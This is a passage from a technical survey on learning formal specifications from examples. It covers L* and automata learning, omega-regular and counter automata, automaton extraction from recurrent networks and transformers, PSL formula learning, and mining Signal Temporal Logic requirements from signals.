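Suppose the number of pickups must be a multiple of three. The learner starts with the beginning ε and the continuation ε. The teacher accepts ε and b but rejects a, so the extension a has a new row and the learner adds a to the main beginnings. Now aa and ab have the same row as a, which closes the table. The resulting DFA has two states and accepts only traces without pickups.

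The teacher answers the equivalence query with the counterexample aaa. The learner adds this trace and its prefixes to the table, which makes the table inconsistent. The rows of a and aa are equal, but adding one more pickup to each gives aa, which the teacher rejects, and aaa, which it accepts. L\* therefore adds the continuation a as a second column.

| Main beginning | Verdict with nothing added | Verdict with a added | Pickups so far, modulo 3 |
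|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject | 0 |
| a | reject | reject | 1 |
| aa | reject | accept | 2 |
| aaa | accept | reject | 0 |

The extensions produce no new rows, so the next DFA has three states and is correct. The learner has queried 14 traces and proposed two automata, with no prior information that the property involved counting or the number three.

Any two distinct rows differ on some continuation, which separates the beginnings they represent, so L\* never creates more states than there are Myhill-Nerode classes. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, gave the first machine-checked proof that the classical algorithm is correct, and their proof applies to the executable program itself. If the teacher's answers fit some regular property and every counterexample is genuine, L\* terminates with a DFA no larger than the smallest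 correct one. To guarantee that the DFA is also correct, the teacher must never approve a wrong one.

The second demand is harder to meet, because someone who can reliably spot any error in a complete automaton hardly needs a learner. Roy and Huang's formula learner avoids this problem because it has a finite list of candidates and can stop when they run out. L\* has no such list because it doesn't limit the size of the automaton. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) notes that in practice people replace equivalence queries with systematic testing.

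Random testing at least allows a calculation. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use a standard bound. Let τ be the highest error rate the user will tolerate and δ the acceptable risk of approving an automaton that exceeds it. At the i-th equivalence query, the learner tests

n = (1/τ)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random examples. An automaton with an error rate above τ passes n tests with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ, which is at most δ/2ⁱ for this n. Adding up these risks over all queries gives at most δ. With τ and δ both at 5 per cent, the first query takes 74 labelled traces and the second takes 88, which is a lot to ask of a person.

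The bound also depends on the distribution the random traces are drawn from. If only 1 per cent of them contain three or more pickups, the first DFA in the example above, which forbids all pickups, is wrong on at most 1 per cent of traces and will probably pass.

L\* works best when a program can answer the queries. Mascherbauer and Aichernig list cases in which researchers used learned models to find security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and violations of the published standards in implementations of SSH. The learned automaton in such a case describes what the program does, and the requirement comes from the standard. A robot's log can't answer new questions, so L\* needs either a person to label traces or a simulator with a known way to judge them. (Some methods learn a DFA from unlabelled demonstrations instead, by treating it as the task the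 demonstrator had in mind.)

### Infinite traces

For systems that should run indefinitely, each example is again a finite beginning u followed by a loop v that repeats forever. This form is convenient partly because it can be stored finitely. It also loses no information, since Büchi showed that two omega-regular properties that agree on all traces of this form agree on every infinite trace.

Beginnings that the Myhill-Nerode relation distinguishes still need different states, but the relation no longer finds all the states an automaton needs. *A novel family of finite automata for recognizing and learning ω-regular languages* (Li, Schewe and Tang, 2023) gives the example "aa occurs infinitely often", which for the robot means making two pickups in a row infinitely often. No finite beginning affects whether this happens, so all beginnings are equivalent and the relation has a single class.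 Yet a deterministic automaton needs at least two states, because it must track whether the previous step was a pickup. A property may also have several smallest deterministic automata with different structures, so a learner has no single target.

Progress has therefore been slower than for DFAs. Bohn and Löding work with parity automata, which put a number on each transition and accept a trace if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Deterministic parity automata can recognise every omega-regular property. Bohn and Löding's learner first merges states to infer which beginnings and loops it must distinguish, then uses these distinctions to assign numbers to the beginnings of the examples. Finally, it runs an active learner that treats these numbers as a teacher's answers and extends them to all finite traces.

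This was the first polynomial-time passive learner for deterministic automata that can find any omega-regular property given enough examples. It may need a very large sample, though. The best general bound on the number of examples is exponential in the size of the smallest parity automaton, and becomes polynomial only when two measures of the property's complexity stay fixed.

Löding and Walukiewicz (2025), in *Minimal History-Deterministic Co-Büchi Automata*, achieve both polynomial time and polynomial data by restricting which properties can be learned. A co-Büchi automaton accepts a trace if some run uses certain marked transitions only finitely often, which suits requirements of the form "from some point on, always". A *history-deterministic* automaton may offer several next states, but a fixed strategy can choose correctly among them based on what the automaton has read so far. Each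 property in this class has a unique smallest automaton of this kind, which they describe using an equivalence relation on pairs of finite traces rather than on single traces.

"Two pickups in a row occur infinitely often" is not a co-Büchi property, but its negation is. A user who suspects a requirement of this kind can swap the positive and negative labels and learn the negation instead. If a requirement combines this kind of property with a co-Büchi property, neither labelling alone will be enough.

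Another approach keeps the DFAs and changes how they read the trace. In a *family of DFAs*, one automaton reads u, and the state it reaches selects a second automaton to read v. DFA learners then apply almost directly, but the pairs (u, v), (uv, v) and (u, vv) all describe the same infinite trace. A learned family may accept one pair and reject another, in which case it may not define an omega-regular property. *Saturation Problems for Families of Automata* (Bohn, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time test for such conflicts and uses it to build the first polynomial learners, one active and one passive, for representations of all omega-regular properties. These learners are polynomial in the size of the family, which can be exponentially larger or smaller than a parity automaton for the same property.

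*Layered automata* (Casares, Löding and Walukiewicz, 2026) provides a better foundation. It proves that every omega-regular property has a unique smallest automaton of a new kind, described by equivalence relations similar to those of Myhill and Nerode. This automaton is never larger than the smallest deterministic parity automaton for the same property. A learner based on it seems an obvious next step. But whether a layered automaton accepts an input depends on a game between two players who choose the transitions, so the automaton would be hard to show an engineer as a specification.

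### Adding a stack or a counter

A pushdown automaton adds a stack to the finite set of states so that it can match subroutine calls with their returns. General pushdown automata are hard to work with, so most learners assume the *visibly* pushdown kind, in which the input letter alone determines whether the automaton pushes onto the stack, pops from it or leaves it unchanged. In a program's log, "call" would push and "return" would pop. A one-counter automaton is simpler still, with a single number that it can raise, lower and compare with zero.

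Guha and colleagues show that methods for learning finite automata can also be used to learn one-counter automata. Their passive learner, OPNI, receives the usual labeled examples and the counter's value after each prefix of each example. It tags each letter with whether the counter is zero at that point and adds examples that prevent merges between states with incompatible counter changes. It then runs ordinary RPNI and translates the resulting DFA back into a one-counter automaton.

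They also built an active learner around OPNI and compared it with MinOCA, an earlier SAT-based tool. On randomly generated automata, MinOCA failed on most targets with more than 12 states, while the new learner handled much larger ones. When the letters determined the counter, it learned most automata with up to 60 states and nearly half of those with 100. Unlike MinOCA, the new learner is not guaranteed to find the smallest automaton or to finish.

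The counter values help the learner a great deal, since they reveal part of the memory it is supposed to infer. For calls and returns, the counter value is the depth, which anyone can compute from the log. For a robot whose hidden counter tracks, say, the objects still on its tray, somebody has to decide which events raise the count and which lower it, much as somebody had to supply the alternating proposition for LTL. V-Star, a 2024 tool by Jia and Tan, removes some of this work by using queries to infer the nesting structure of inputs such as JSON and XML.

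### Automata from neural networks

A neural network trained to classify traces is a convenient teacher because it can answer any number of membership queries, but equivalence queries are harder. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) found a way to answer them for recurrent networks, which read a trace one step at a time and update a vector of numbers. Their method divides the space of these vectors into regions and treats each region as a state. This gives a rough second automaton to compare with the DFA that L\* proposes. If the two disagree, either the proposed DFA does not match the network, which yields a counterexample, or the division is too coarse and the method refines it.

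Work on nested structure followed in 2021. Yellin and Weiss inferred context-free grammars from the pattern in the growing DFAs this method produces, and another group used its VPL\* algorithm to extract visibly pushdown grammars from recurrent networks. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite alphabets.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no vector that they update from step to step. Instead, Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output layer. They trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of 32 letters from seven regular languages and tested them on sequences of 100 letters. For the six languages that LTL can express, the method recovered the exact target automaton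 in 17 of 18 runs.

On parity, the seventh language, the transformers failed to generalise. Their accuracy on the last ten positions of the long sequences was 46 per cent, no better than guessing. The method nevertheless extracted the correct parity automaton in two of three runs. It had compared the automaton with the network only on fairly short sequences, where the network was right. An extracted automaton can therefore describe the network poorly even when it specifies the intended property perfectly.

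Extraction was more revealing when the training data contained only positive examples. On the language of sequences containing only ones, the transformers scored zero on the last ten positions of the test sequences, but the extracted automaton matched their behaviour perfectly. It lacked the state for traces that have already violated this rule, because the training data contained no such traces. Training only on recordings of good behaviour should leave the same gap.

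da Silva and Yovine extract visibly pushdown grammars from transformers using nothing but the network's accept and reject decisions. VPL\* never asks the network about a sequence with unmatched brackets. It records every such sequence as rejected, on the assumption that the network follows a visibly pushdown grammar. da Silva and Yovine ask anyway. On 15 targets that really were of this kind, none of 24,228 ill-matched queries got an "accept".

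They then tried a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. The original procedure extracted the correct two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. Their own version tested the same network on 12,001 unbalanced sequences, of which the network accepted 9,535. The learner chose these sequences, so the figure does not estimate the network's overall error rate. But even one accepted sequence with a missing bracket shows that the two-rule grammar does not describe the network's behaviour.

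## The case for adding regular expressions to the logic

A DFA can count, but it puts every rule the robot must follow into one diagram. Suppose the robot has to check its brakes at every tenth step and its battery at every seventh. A single DFA for both rules must track the step number modulo 70, so it needs 71 states including one for failure, and exact learners already struggle with random samples at 16. In a logic, the two rules are two short formulas joined by "and". (Learners that return several small DFAs get some of this benefit too.)

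Roy and colleagues' 2020 learner therefore still produces formulas, but in the Property Specification Language (PSL), the IEEE standard that combines LTL with regular expressions. PSL can express every omega-regular property, and its formulas can be far shorter than LTL formulas that fit the same examples. Roy and colleagues also consider regular expressions easy to understand, though they don't test this on readers.

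### The triggers operator

A regular expression describes finite stretches of a trace. The simplest ones are propositional formulas such as pickup ∧ ¬slow, which match a single step. Two expressions written side by side match consecutive stretches, + means a choice between two expressions, and a star means zero or more repetitions. So "true true" matches any two steps, and (true true)\* matches any stretch of even length.

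Roy and colleagues use a version of PSL that adds one operator to LTL. The formula ρ ↦ φ, read "ρ triggers φ", holds at a position if φ holds at the last step of every non-empty stretch that starts there and matches the regular expression ρ. If no stretch matches, the formula holds.

| Requirement | PSL formula |
|---|---|
| p holds at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on | true (true true)\* ↦ p |
| p holds at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on | (true true)\* ↦ p |
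| After every second pickup, the robot eventually recharges | ((¬pickup)\* pickup (¬pickup)\* pickup)\* ↦ F recharge |

Roy and colleagues give the formula in the second row for "p at every second step". Stretches of even length end at steps 1, 3 and 5, so their formula starts one step later than Wolper's property. The extra "true" in the first row corrects this. The formula in the last row counts pickups instead of steps, which an added clock proposition could not do.

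Triggers can replace LTL's operators. On infinite traces, X p is the same as true true ↦ p, G p is the same as true\* ↦ p, and p U q is the same as ¬(p\* true ↦ ¬q). Lange reports in *Linear Time Logics Around PSL* that the dual of triggers (some matching stretch ends where φ holds) can express every omega-regular property without any other temporal operator. Triggers has the same power because it can be written by negating φ, applying the dual, and negating the result.

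Other logics are as expressive as PSL or its finite-trace counterpart. De Giacomo and Vardi's linear dynamic logic on finite traces also attaches regular expressions to formulas and covers all the regular languages. Wolper's own remedy, extended temporal logic (ETL), adds a temporal operator for every right-linear grammar, a notation equivalent to finite automata. ETL is no harder to decide than LTL, but Lange lists its inconvenient syntax among the likely reasons it never caught on.

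### A formula that stays the same size

In Wolper's trace w(i), p holds at the first i steps, fails at the next, and holds at every later step. The PSL formula (p p)\* ↦ X p separates w(2n) from w(2n + 1) for every n ≥ 1. It requires p to hold immediately after every even-length run of p's that starts at step 0. The table shows the case n = 2.

| Matching stretch | Step that must have p | p there in w(4)? | p there in w(5)? |
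|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Steps 0 to 3 | 4 | No, this is the gap | Yes |

A longer stretch cannot match, because it would have to include the gap. The formula is therefore false on w(4) and true on w(5). In general, it is true exactly when the block of p's has odd length.

Roy and colleagues print the labels the other way round, with the even block as the positive example. *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification*, Roy's 2024 doctoral thesis, which includes the PSL learner, repeats them. Under the definition of triggers in both works, the formula is inconsistent with the sample as labelled. Swapping the labels or putting ¬ in front of the formula fixes this. The formula has a fixed size either way, so the result stands.

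Any LTL formula for the same pair needs size at least 2n, even if it reuses subformulas. Wolper's proof still works if n counts only the nesting depth of next-operators, and nested next-operators always give distinct subformulas. The smallest LTL formula is p with 2n next-operators in front, which has size 2n + 1. The PSL formula has size 5, counting p, p p, (p p)\*, X p and the whole formula.

At n = 50, the PSL formula has size 5 and the LTL formula has size 101. But at n = 1 the LTL formula, X X p, is smaller, and at n = 2 the two are the same size. A learner that searches for the smallest PSL formula may therefore return an LTL formula when its examples are short, even if the intended property involves counting.

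### Searching for formulas and expressions together

The PSL learner extends Neider and Gavran's SAT encoding, which looks for a consistent formula with n nodes and raises n until one exists. Formulas and regular expressions share one graph, in which a repeated part gets only one node. For example, (p q) ↦ X q has five nodes because both occurrences of q share one.

This shared node has two roles. In X q, it is a formula, which is true or false at a position. In p q, it is an expression, which matches some stretches and not others. The encoding therefore has two families of variables for each trace:

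- y(i, k) records whether the formula at node k is true at position i.
- z(i, j, k) records whether the expression at node k matches the stretch from position i up to but not including position j.

Constraints then encode the operators' definitions. If node k concatenates two expressions, z(i, j, k) is true exactly when some position t splits the stretch so that the left child matches the part before t and the right child matches the rest. If node k is a triggers operator, y(i, k) is true exactly when the right child holds at position j − 1 for every j where the left child matches the stretch from i to j. Further constraints rule out meaningless combinations, such as a star applied to an "until" formula.

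The difficulty is that each example ends in a loop that repeats forever. In LTL, the truth of a formula at a position depends only on what follows, which is the same on every pass through the loop, so checking one copy of the loop is enough. Whether a regular expression matches also depends on how many steps have passed since the start of the match, so one copy may not be enough. Roy and colleagues illustrate this with the trace {}, {p}, {}, {}, … and the formula (true true)\* ↦ p. The non-repeating beginning is {}, {p}, and the loop is a single {}. With one copy of the loop, the only step to check is step 1, where p holds. A second copy adds step 3, where p is false, so the formula fails.

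To see how many copies are enough, suppose an automaton with m states recognises the expression and the loop has length ℓ. At each step inside the loop, there are mℓ possible combinations of automaton state and loop position. If a match continues for more than mℓ steps, some combination occurs twice. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences leaves a shorter match that ends at the same place in the loop. Longer matches therefore never add a new place where φ has to hold. Roy and colleagues use 2^n as an upper limit for m and add one more copy for matches that start partway through the loop, which gives 2^n + 1 copies.

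(The proof in 2020 used a DFA, which can need more than 2^n states when expressions share parts. Roy's thesis uses a nondeterministic automaton, which avoids this problem.)

The limit is higher than most expressions need, but in the worst case it must grow exponentially. If each new node joins the previous expression to itself, ten nodes turn a single step into 1,024 steps. An expression built this way can express a very large period, and the learner has to unroll a short loop many times before the first match ends.

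This makes the encoding very large. For a trace with a beginning of 5 steps and a loop of 10, the full encoding of a five-node formula has 15 y-variables and 56,616 z-variables per node. The brake-check rule takes about ten nodes if "true" has to be built as p ∨ ¬p, which raises the count to about 53 million z-variables per node for a single trace. The prototype reduces this number by fixing how many nodes are regular expressions and creating z-variables only for those. It still covers all formulas because it tries every possible number of expression nodes before it raises n.

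### What the experiments found

Roy and colleagues compared their prototype with Neider and Gavran's LTL learner on two sets of samples. The first set, from Neider and Gavran, contained 1,217 samples generated from common LTL properties. The second contained 390 samples generated from PSL formulas that are common in practice, such as (p₁ p₂)\* ↦ q. Each sample in the second set had up to 500 traces, with a median of 100, and no trace had more than 15 steps in its beginning and loop combined. Each learner had 1,800 seconds per sample on a single processor core.

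| Share of samples on which the learner ran out of time | 1,217 LTL-style samples | 390 PSL-style samples |
|---|---|---|
| PSL learner | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| LTL learner | 24.8% | 53.6% |

Roy and colleagues were surprised that the difference was so small, given how much larger the PSL encoding is. The PSL learner was even faster on 25 samples, because it could stop at a smaller formula. On the LTL-style samples, however, the extra operators caused about 165 additional timeouts and brought almost no benefit, since the PSL learner mostly returned LTL formulas of the same size as the LTL learner's.

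The PSL-style samples are the better test of the idea. The PSL learner finished about 171 of them and used operators outside LTL in 68 results. In 40 cases, about one sample in ten, it recovered the exact property that generated the sample. Across both sets, it found a smaller formula than the LTL learner 52 times.

These results show that a program can find a counting property in examples without a template or a hint about the period, but they are otherwise fairly modest. The learner returned a plain LTL formula for roughly 100 of the PSL-style samples it finished, either because the sample did not require a regular expression or because the generating property had a small LTL equivalent. All the data were synthetic and correctly labelled. The LTL learner in the comparison dates from 2018, and later tools such as Bolt would probably put the PSL learner further behind on speed.

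### Few successors for PSL, more for regular expressions

PSL learning has hardly developed since. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) lists learners for various temporal logics, with five entries for LTL and one for PSL, the 2020 paper. Roy's thesis reports the same experiments and leaves the same problems for future work, including noisy data. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) proposed linear dynamic logic as a future target, but nobody seems to have published a learner for it. Neider and Roy, who both worked on the PSL learner, confined their 2025 survey to LTL, which they call the de facto standard for reactive systems.

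One promising route would be to drop the SAT solver and enumerate formulas instead. Bordais and Neider report that enumeration is now the most efficient approach in practice, although many learners that use it come without a proof that they stop. Bordais and Neider's framework provides a stopping point because the smallest consistent formula, if one exists, is no larger than the number of different ways formulas can behave on the sample.

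They don't apply the framework to PSL, but it allows formulas of several types, as PSL would require. On a finite trace, expressions that match the same stretches are interchangeable, so the argument should carry over. A learner could then keep one expression from each interchangeable group and discard the rest.

Roy and colleagues noted that a small change to their algorithm would make it learn the smallest regular expression for a set of finite strings. This narrower problem has seen more progress. Valizadeh, Gorinski and colleagues (2023), in *Correct and Optimal*, used a solver that runs on graphics processors to find minimal expressions for thousands of problems, and published them as a challenge for machine learning. Each problem has at most ten positive and ten negative strings, none longer than ten characters. The solver slows down badly with larger alphabets, so the strings contain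 only 0s and 1s and can represent traces with only one proposition.

*ReSyn* (Kim, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee of a smallest expression and trains small neural networks instead. Some networks determine whether to cut the positive strings into consecutive segments or sort them into groups, and another generates an expression for each segment or group. The test included 1,752 human-written expressions for processing text. The table compares the system's results from a wide search with those of GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025.

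| On the 1,752 human-written expressions | ReSyn | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified every given example correctly | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| Classified every held-out example correctly | 50.3% | 48.9% |

Both systems fit the examples far more often than they find the intended pattern. It is also unclear how much of this would transfer to PSL. ReSyn learned from large collections of text patterns, and no comparable collection of temporal specifications exists. A text pattern also applies to a whole string, whereas an expression in PSL has to work with the formula it triggers.

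Even in chip design, where PSL comes from, some current work infers LTL. *RTLuminate* (2026) uses assertions inferred from simulation traces to give feedback on hardware code written by a language model. The assertions come from HARM, an open-source tool that fills temporal templates with propositions taken from the traces.

Templates might be a practical way to add counting as well. Roy and colleagues suggest restricting the regular expressions so that the learner needs fewer copies of each loop. If the only expression allowed were "every k-th step", with k left blank, an automaton with k states could recognise it, and k + 1 copies would be enough. The brake check would then need 11 copies instead of the 1,025 in the general encoding. The learner would still find the period, but someone would first have to suspect that the rule was periodic.

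## The case for logics of time and measured signals

PSL can count steps, but control engineers need requirements about seconds and metres. Typically, the delivery robot must settle at its docking point within 2 seconds and stay within 0.1 metres of it. *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) describes similar needs in systems from heart pacemakers to nuclear power plant cooling. But the numbers are often missing. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) reports that industrial designers work from phrases such as "signal should eventually settle" and compare simulations with them by hand. Learners for real-time logics try to recover the numbers from recorded signals.

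### A logic with clocks and margins

**Metric Temporal Logic** (MTL) attaches time intervals to LTL's operators, so F[0,2.5] deliver means a delivery happens within the next 2.5 seconds. **Signal Temporal Logic** (STL) also allows inequalities over measured values in place of propositions. If d is the robot's distance from its docking point in metres, the docking requirement becomes F[0,2] G[0,1] (d ≤ 0.1), which means the robot must come within 0.1 metres of the docking point at some moment in the first 2 seconds and stay that close for one second.

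An STL formula also has a **robustness**, a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, give the standard definition, which follows the structure of the formula:

- The robustness of d ≤ 0.1 is the margin 0.1 − d.
- "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
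- G takes the smallest value in its interval, and F takes the largest.
- For φ U ψ, each moment in the interval gets the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's smallest value before it. The result is the largest of these.

The table works through a short log with one sample every half second.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
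| Robustness of d ≤ 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Robustness of G[0,1] (d ≤ 0.1) | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |

Each entry in the last row is the smallest of three consecutive margins, starting with the one above it. F[0,2] then takes the largest of the five entries, which is 0.03. The robot meets the requirement with 3 centimetres to spare, and any signal that always stays less than 3 centimetres from this one meets it too. With a deadline of 1 second, only the first three entries count, and the robustness is −0.02. The robot misses that deadline by half a second, but the robustness expresses the miss as 2 centimetres because it measures margins in the signal's values, not in time.

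### Where STL goes beyond LTL

With a fixed sampling step and fixed thresholds, STL is more convenient than LTL but no more expressive. Let "near" be the proposition d ≤ 0.1. At two samples per second, "near for the next second" is near ∧ X(near ∧ X near). If S stands for this formula, the whole requirement, that S holds at some sample within the next two seconds, is S ∨ X(S ∨ X(S ∨ X(S ∨ X S))). Every operator with a bounded time interval can be expanded this way, and an operator without a time bound is already an LTL operator. So under these conditions STL, like LTL, cannot express "p holds at every other step".

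Rewriting the STL formula in LTL increases the number of distinct subformulas from 3 to 13 at two samples per second, and to 601 at a hundred. A new sampling rate also requires a new LTL formula. Asarin and colleagues treat time as a number instead of a sequence of "ticks" partly to avoid this dependence on the sampling rate.

Over dense time, where events can happen at any moment, the rewriting fails. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) gives the example of a scheduler whose job finishes 3.5 time units after release in a good trace and 12.5 units after release in a bad one. Both traces contain the same events in the same order, so they become identical when the times are removed, and no LTL formula can distinguish them. LTL's guarantee of a consistent formula for every finite sample does not help, because the same trace is now both positive and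 negative.

Faster sampling reduces this problem but never removes it. Suppose a logger takes a hundred samples per second and the delivery deadline is 2.5 seconds. If a pickup happens halfway between two samples, deliveries 2.499 and 2.501 seconds later fall between the same two samples and leave the same trace, although only the first meets the deadline. A difference that small rarely matters for a robot, so the argument for dense time is strongest for logs that record the exact time of each event.

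### Finding the numbers for a known template

Asarin and colleagues start from a formula in which parameters replace some of the constants, and look for all parameter values for which the recorded signals satisfy the formula. For the docking log, the formula could be F[0,s] G[0,1] (d ≤ p), where the deadline s and the distance p are unknown. The table gives the smallest p that works for each deadline when d is checked only at the sampled times.

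| Deadline s (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance p (metres) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Increasing either number makes the formula easier to satisfy, so any pair looser than one in the table also fits the log. The four pairs in the table form a Pareto frontier, where neither number can shrink unless the other grows. All four fit the log equally well, so an engineer has to decide whether speed or precision matters more.

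Tight parameter values are the natural choice when all the examples are positive, because a loose enough formula fits any signal. But with the tightest values, the examples only barely satisfy the formula. Asarin and colleagues recognise that values well inside the permitted range may be safer, and suggest showing the user the trade-off.

Their test used a signal with 1,024 samples and the template G(x ≥ p → F[0,s₂] G[0,s₁] (x < p)). Whenever x reaches p, it must drop below p within s₂ seconds and stay there for s₁ seconds. They first computed the exact set of parameter values by algebra. This took 3 seconds with the signal reduced to 8 samples and 84 seconds with 16, where the answer consisted of 37,709 inequalities. With 32 samples, the computation timed out after ten minutes.

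Their second method handled all 1,024 samples by trying particular parameter values and checking whether the signal satisfies the resulting formula. If it does, it also satisfies the formula for all looser values, and if it doesn't, it also fails for all tighter ones, so the unexplored region around the frontier shrinks quickly. Each check takes time proportional to the length of the signal, but the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. *Efficient Parametric Identification for STL* describes a later algorithm that avoids both the algebra and the search by working through the formula recursively, much as a monitor does.

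### Using a simulator to find counterexamples

A fixed log may simply not contain the worst behaviour of the system. Jin and colleagues therefore use a simulation of the whole control loop, with the controller connected to a model of the physical machine. Given a template, they repeat three steps:

1. Find the tightest parameter values for which the template holds on all simulations so far.
2. Search for an input that makes the model violate the resulting formula, by driving its robustness as low as possible (engineers call this falsification).
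3. If the search succeeds, add the new simulation to the collection and start again. Otherwise, return the formula.

One example is an automatic transmission that should keep the engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the vehicle below 120 miles per hour. A simulation violates both limits, but the engineer can't tell from this how far off the design is. Replacing the two limits with parameters and running the loop gives estimates of the highest speeds the model can reach. The estimates have to be tight because the model would also satisfy a uselessly loose limit, such as the speed of light.

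If the third step finds no violation, that does not prove the formula correct, because no algorithm can find a violation in every system of this kind that has one. The returned formula is only one that an extensive search could not refute, though Jin and colleagues argue that it is probably close to the truth. Even a correct formula only describes the system, and *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* treats such results as "de facto" specifications that an engineer should then refine into requirements.

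The description can also expose a fault. To find out whether a signal can oscillate too widely, Jin and colleagues suggest mining the opposite property, that it settles to some value within some time. The search then uses each proposed formula to look for behaviour that earlier simulations did not cover. When they applied requirement mining to an industrial model of airflow in a car engine, they found a bug, which a designer confirmed.

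### Learning the shape of the formula

Other learners choose the formula's structure as well as its numbers. In 2016 Bombara and colleagues used decision trees, which classify signals as acceptable or unacceptable through a series of tests. As Bartocci and colleagues describe the method, each test comes from a list of simple shapes, such as F, G, F G or G F applied to an inequality. At each node, the learner picks the shape and numbers that best separate the signals reaching that node, preferring tests that separate them by a wide margin of robustness. It then splits the signals by the result and repeats this on each part until nearly all the signals in a part have the same label or the tree is deep enough.

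The tree translates directly into STL. If the root tests φ and its two branches give the formulas α and β, the whole formula is (φ ∧ α) ∨ (¬φ ∧ β). Deep trees produce long formulas that may fit only the training data, so a later version prunes the trees.

Bartocci and colleagues also list an enumerative method from 2020, which is limited to formulas where increasing a given parameter either always makes the formula easier to satisfy or always makes it harder. For such formulas, a search like Asarin's can find the parameter values for each candidate structure. Few methods include the "until" operator, because learning formulas that contain it tends to require genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine formulas.

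When a learner can request labels, it can also choose its own signals. Roy and Huang describe an active STL learner by Linard and Tůmová that grows a decision tree from a teacher's answers. The learner needs a way to measure how far its formula is from the target, and Linard and Tůmová showed convergence only in experiments.

Much of the recent work trains formulas in the way engineers train neural networks, by following gradients. A template in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) has one layer of inequalities, followed by layers of Boolean and temporal operators. The learner has to choose between "and" and "or" and between "always" and "eventually". It replaces each such choice with a probability, which it can adjust gradually along with the thresholds and time bounds. (Some of these learners add conformal prediction, a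 statistical method for bounding error rates, as in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025).)

Gradient methods have trouble with the smallest and largest values in the definition of robustness, because a small change in the signal can switch which value counts. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, use a common smooth substitute. For values x₁ to xₙ, the smooth minimum is

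−τ ln(exp(−x₁/τ) + … + exp(−xₙ/τ))

where τ controls the amount of smoothing. For the margins 0.04, 0.06 and 0.03 in the docking log, the true minimum is 0.03. With τ = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.027, which is close enough. With τ = 0.05, it gives about −0.013, so it reports a violation where there is none. TeLEx, a 2017 tool in Bartocci and colleagues' survey, uses a different smooth measure that always keeps the right sign.

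Luo and colleagues extend this approach from single measurements to the shapes of objects. Their formulas can require an object to be inside a region or to the left of another object, and the learner adjusts boundaries and safety margins to fit human demonstrations. *GradSTL* (2025) is a formally verified implementation of differentiable STL. It also accepts irregularly sampled signals, which many earlier tools did not.

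### Formulas that are cheap to monitor

The smallest formula may be a poor choice for a monitor that has to raise an alarm while the system is running. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a few simulated runs. The smallest MTL formula that separates the good runs from the bad ones is F[0,3] brake, which has to hold at every moment of a good run. A monitor may need to wait 3 seconds to check whether it holds. A larger formula, "if an obstacle is too close, the vehicle brakes within 1 second", also separates the runs, and the monitor needs to wait only 1 second.

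This waiting time is the formula's *future-reach*. It is 0 for a proposition, the larger of the two subformulas' values for "and" and "or", and b plus the future-reach of φ for F[a,b] φ or G[a,b] φ. The docking requirement has a future-reach of 2 + 1 = 3 seconds. Raha and colleagues' tool, TEAL, searches for the smallest formula within a user-set limit on future-reach. It extends the SAT approach with a solver that also handles real numbers. For every subformula and every example, the solver's variables hold the start and end times of the intervals in which the subformula is true.

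To test TEAL, Raha and colleagues generated 144 samples from four common patterns, such as "whenever p holds, q follows within 2 seconds". Each sample had 10 to 40 signals with only 4 to 6 recorded points each. TEAL finished 124 runs within the 90-minute limit, and in 108 of these (87.1 per cent) it returned a formula with the original pattern. The average time ranged from 17.5 seconds for the simplest pattern to 31 minutes for the pattern quoted above. Each run started with the future-reach of the correct formula as its limit, which made the task easier.

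Lowering the limit from 4 seconds to 1 raised the average formula size only from 3.4 to 3.9. For some samples, however, no formula within the limit separates the examples.

### Timed automata

A **timed automaton** is a finite automaton with clocks. Its transitions can reset a clock or require the clock's value to be within given bounds. To check the 2.5-second delivery deadline, the automaton resets a clock at each pickup and requires the clock to read at most 2.5 seconds at delivery.

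Merging states as RPNI does is harder here because the Myhill-Nerode relation now has infinitely many classes. Suppose the robot has waited 1 second since the pickup in one beginning and 1.1 seconds in another. If it then delivers after another 1.45 seconds, it meets the deadline only in the first case, so the two beginnings are not equivalent. The same is true for any two different waiting times up to the deadline. A learner therefore has to decide which times to treat alike, how many clocks it needs, and when to reset them.

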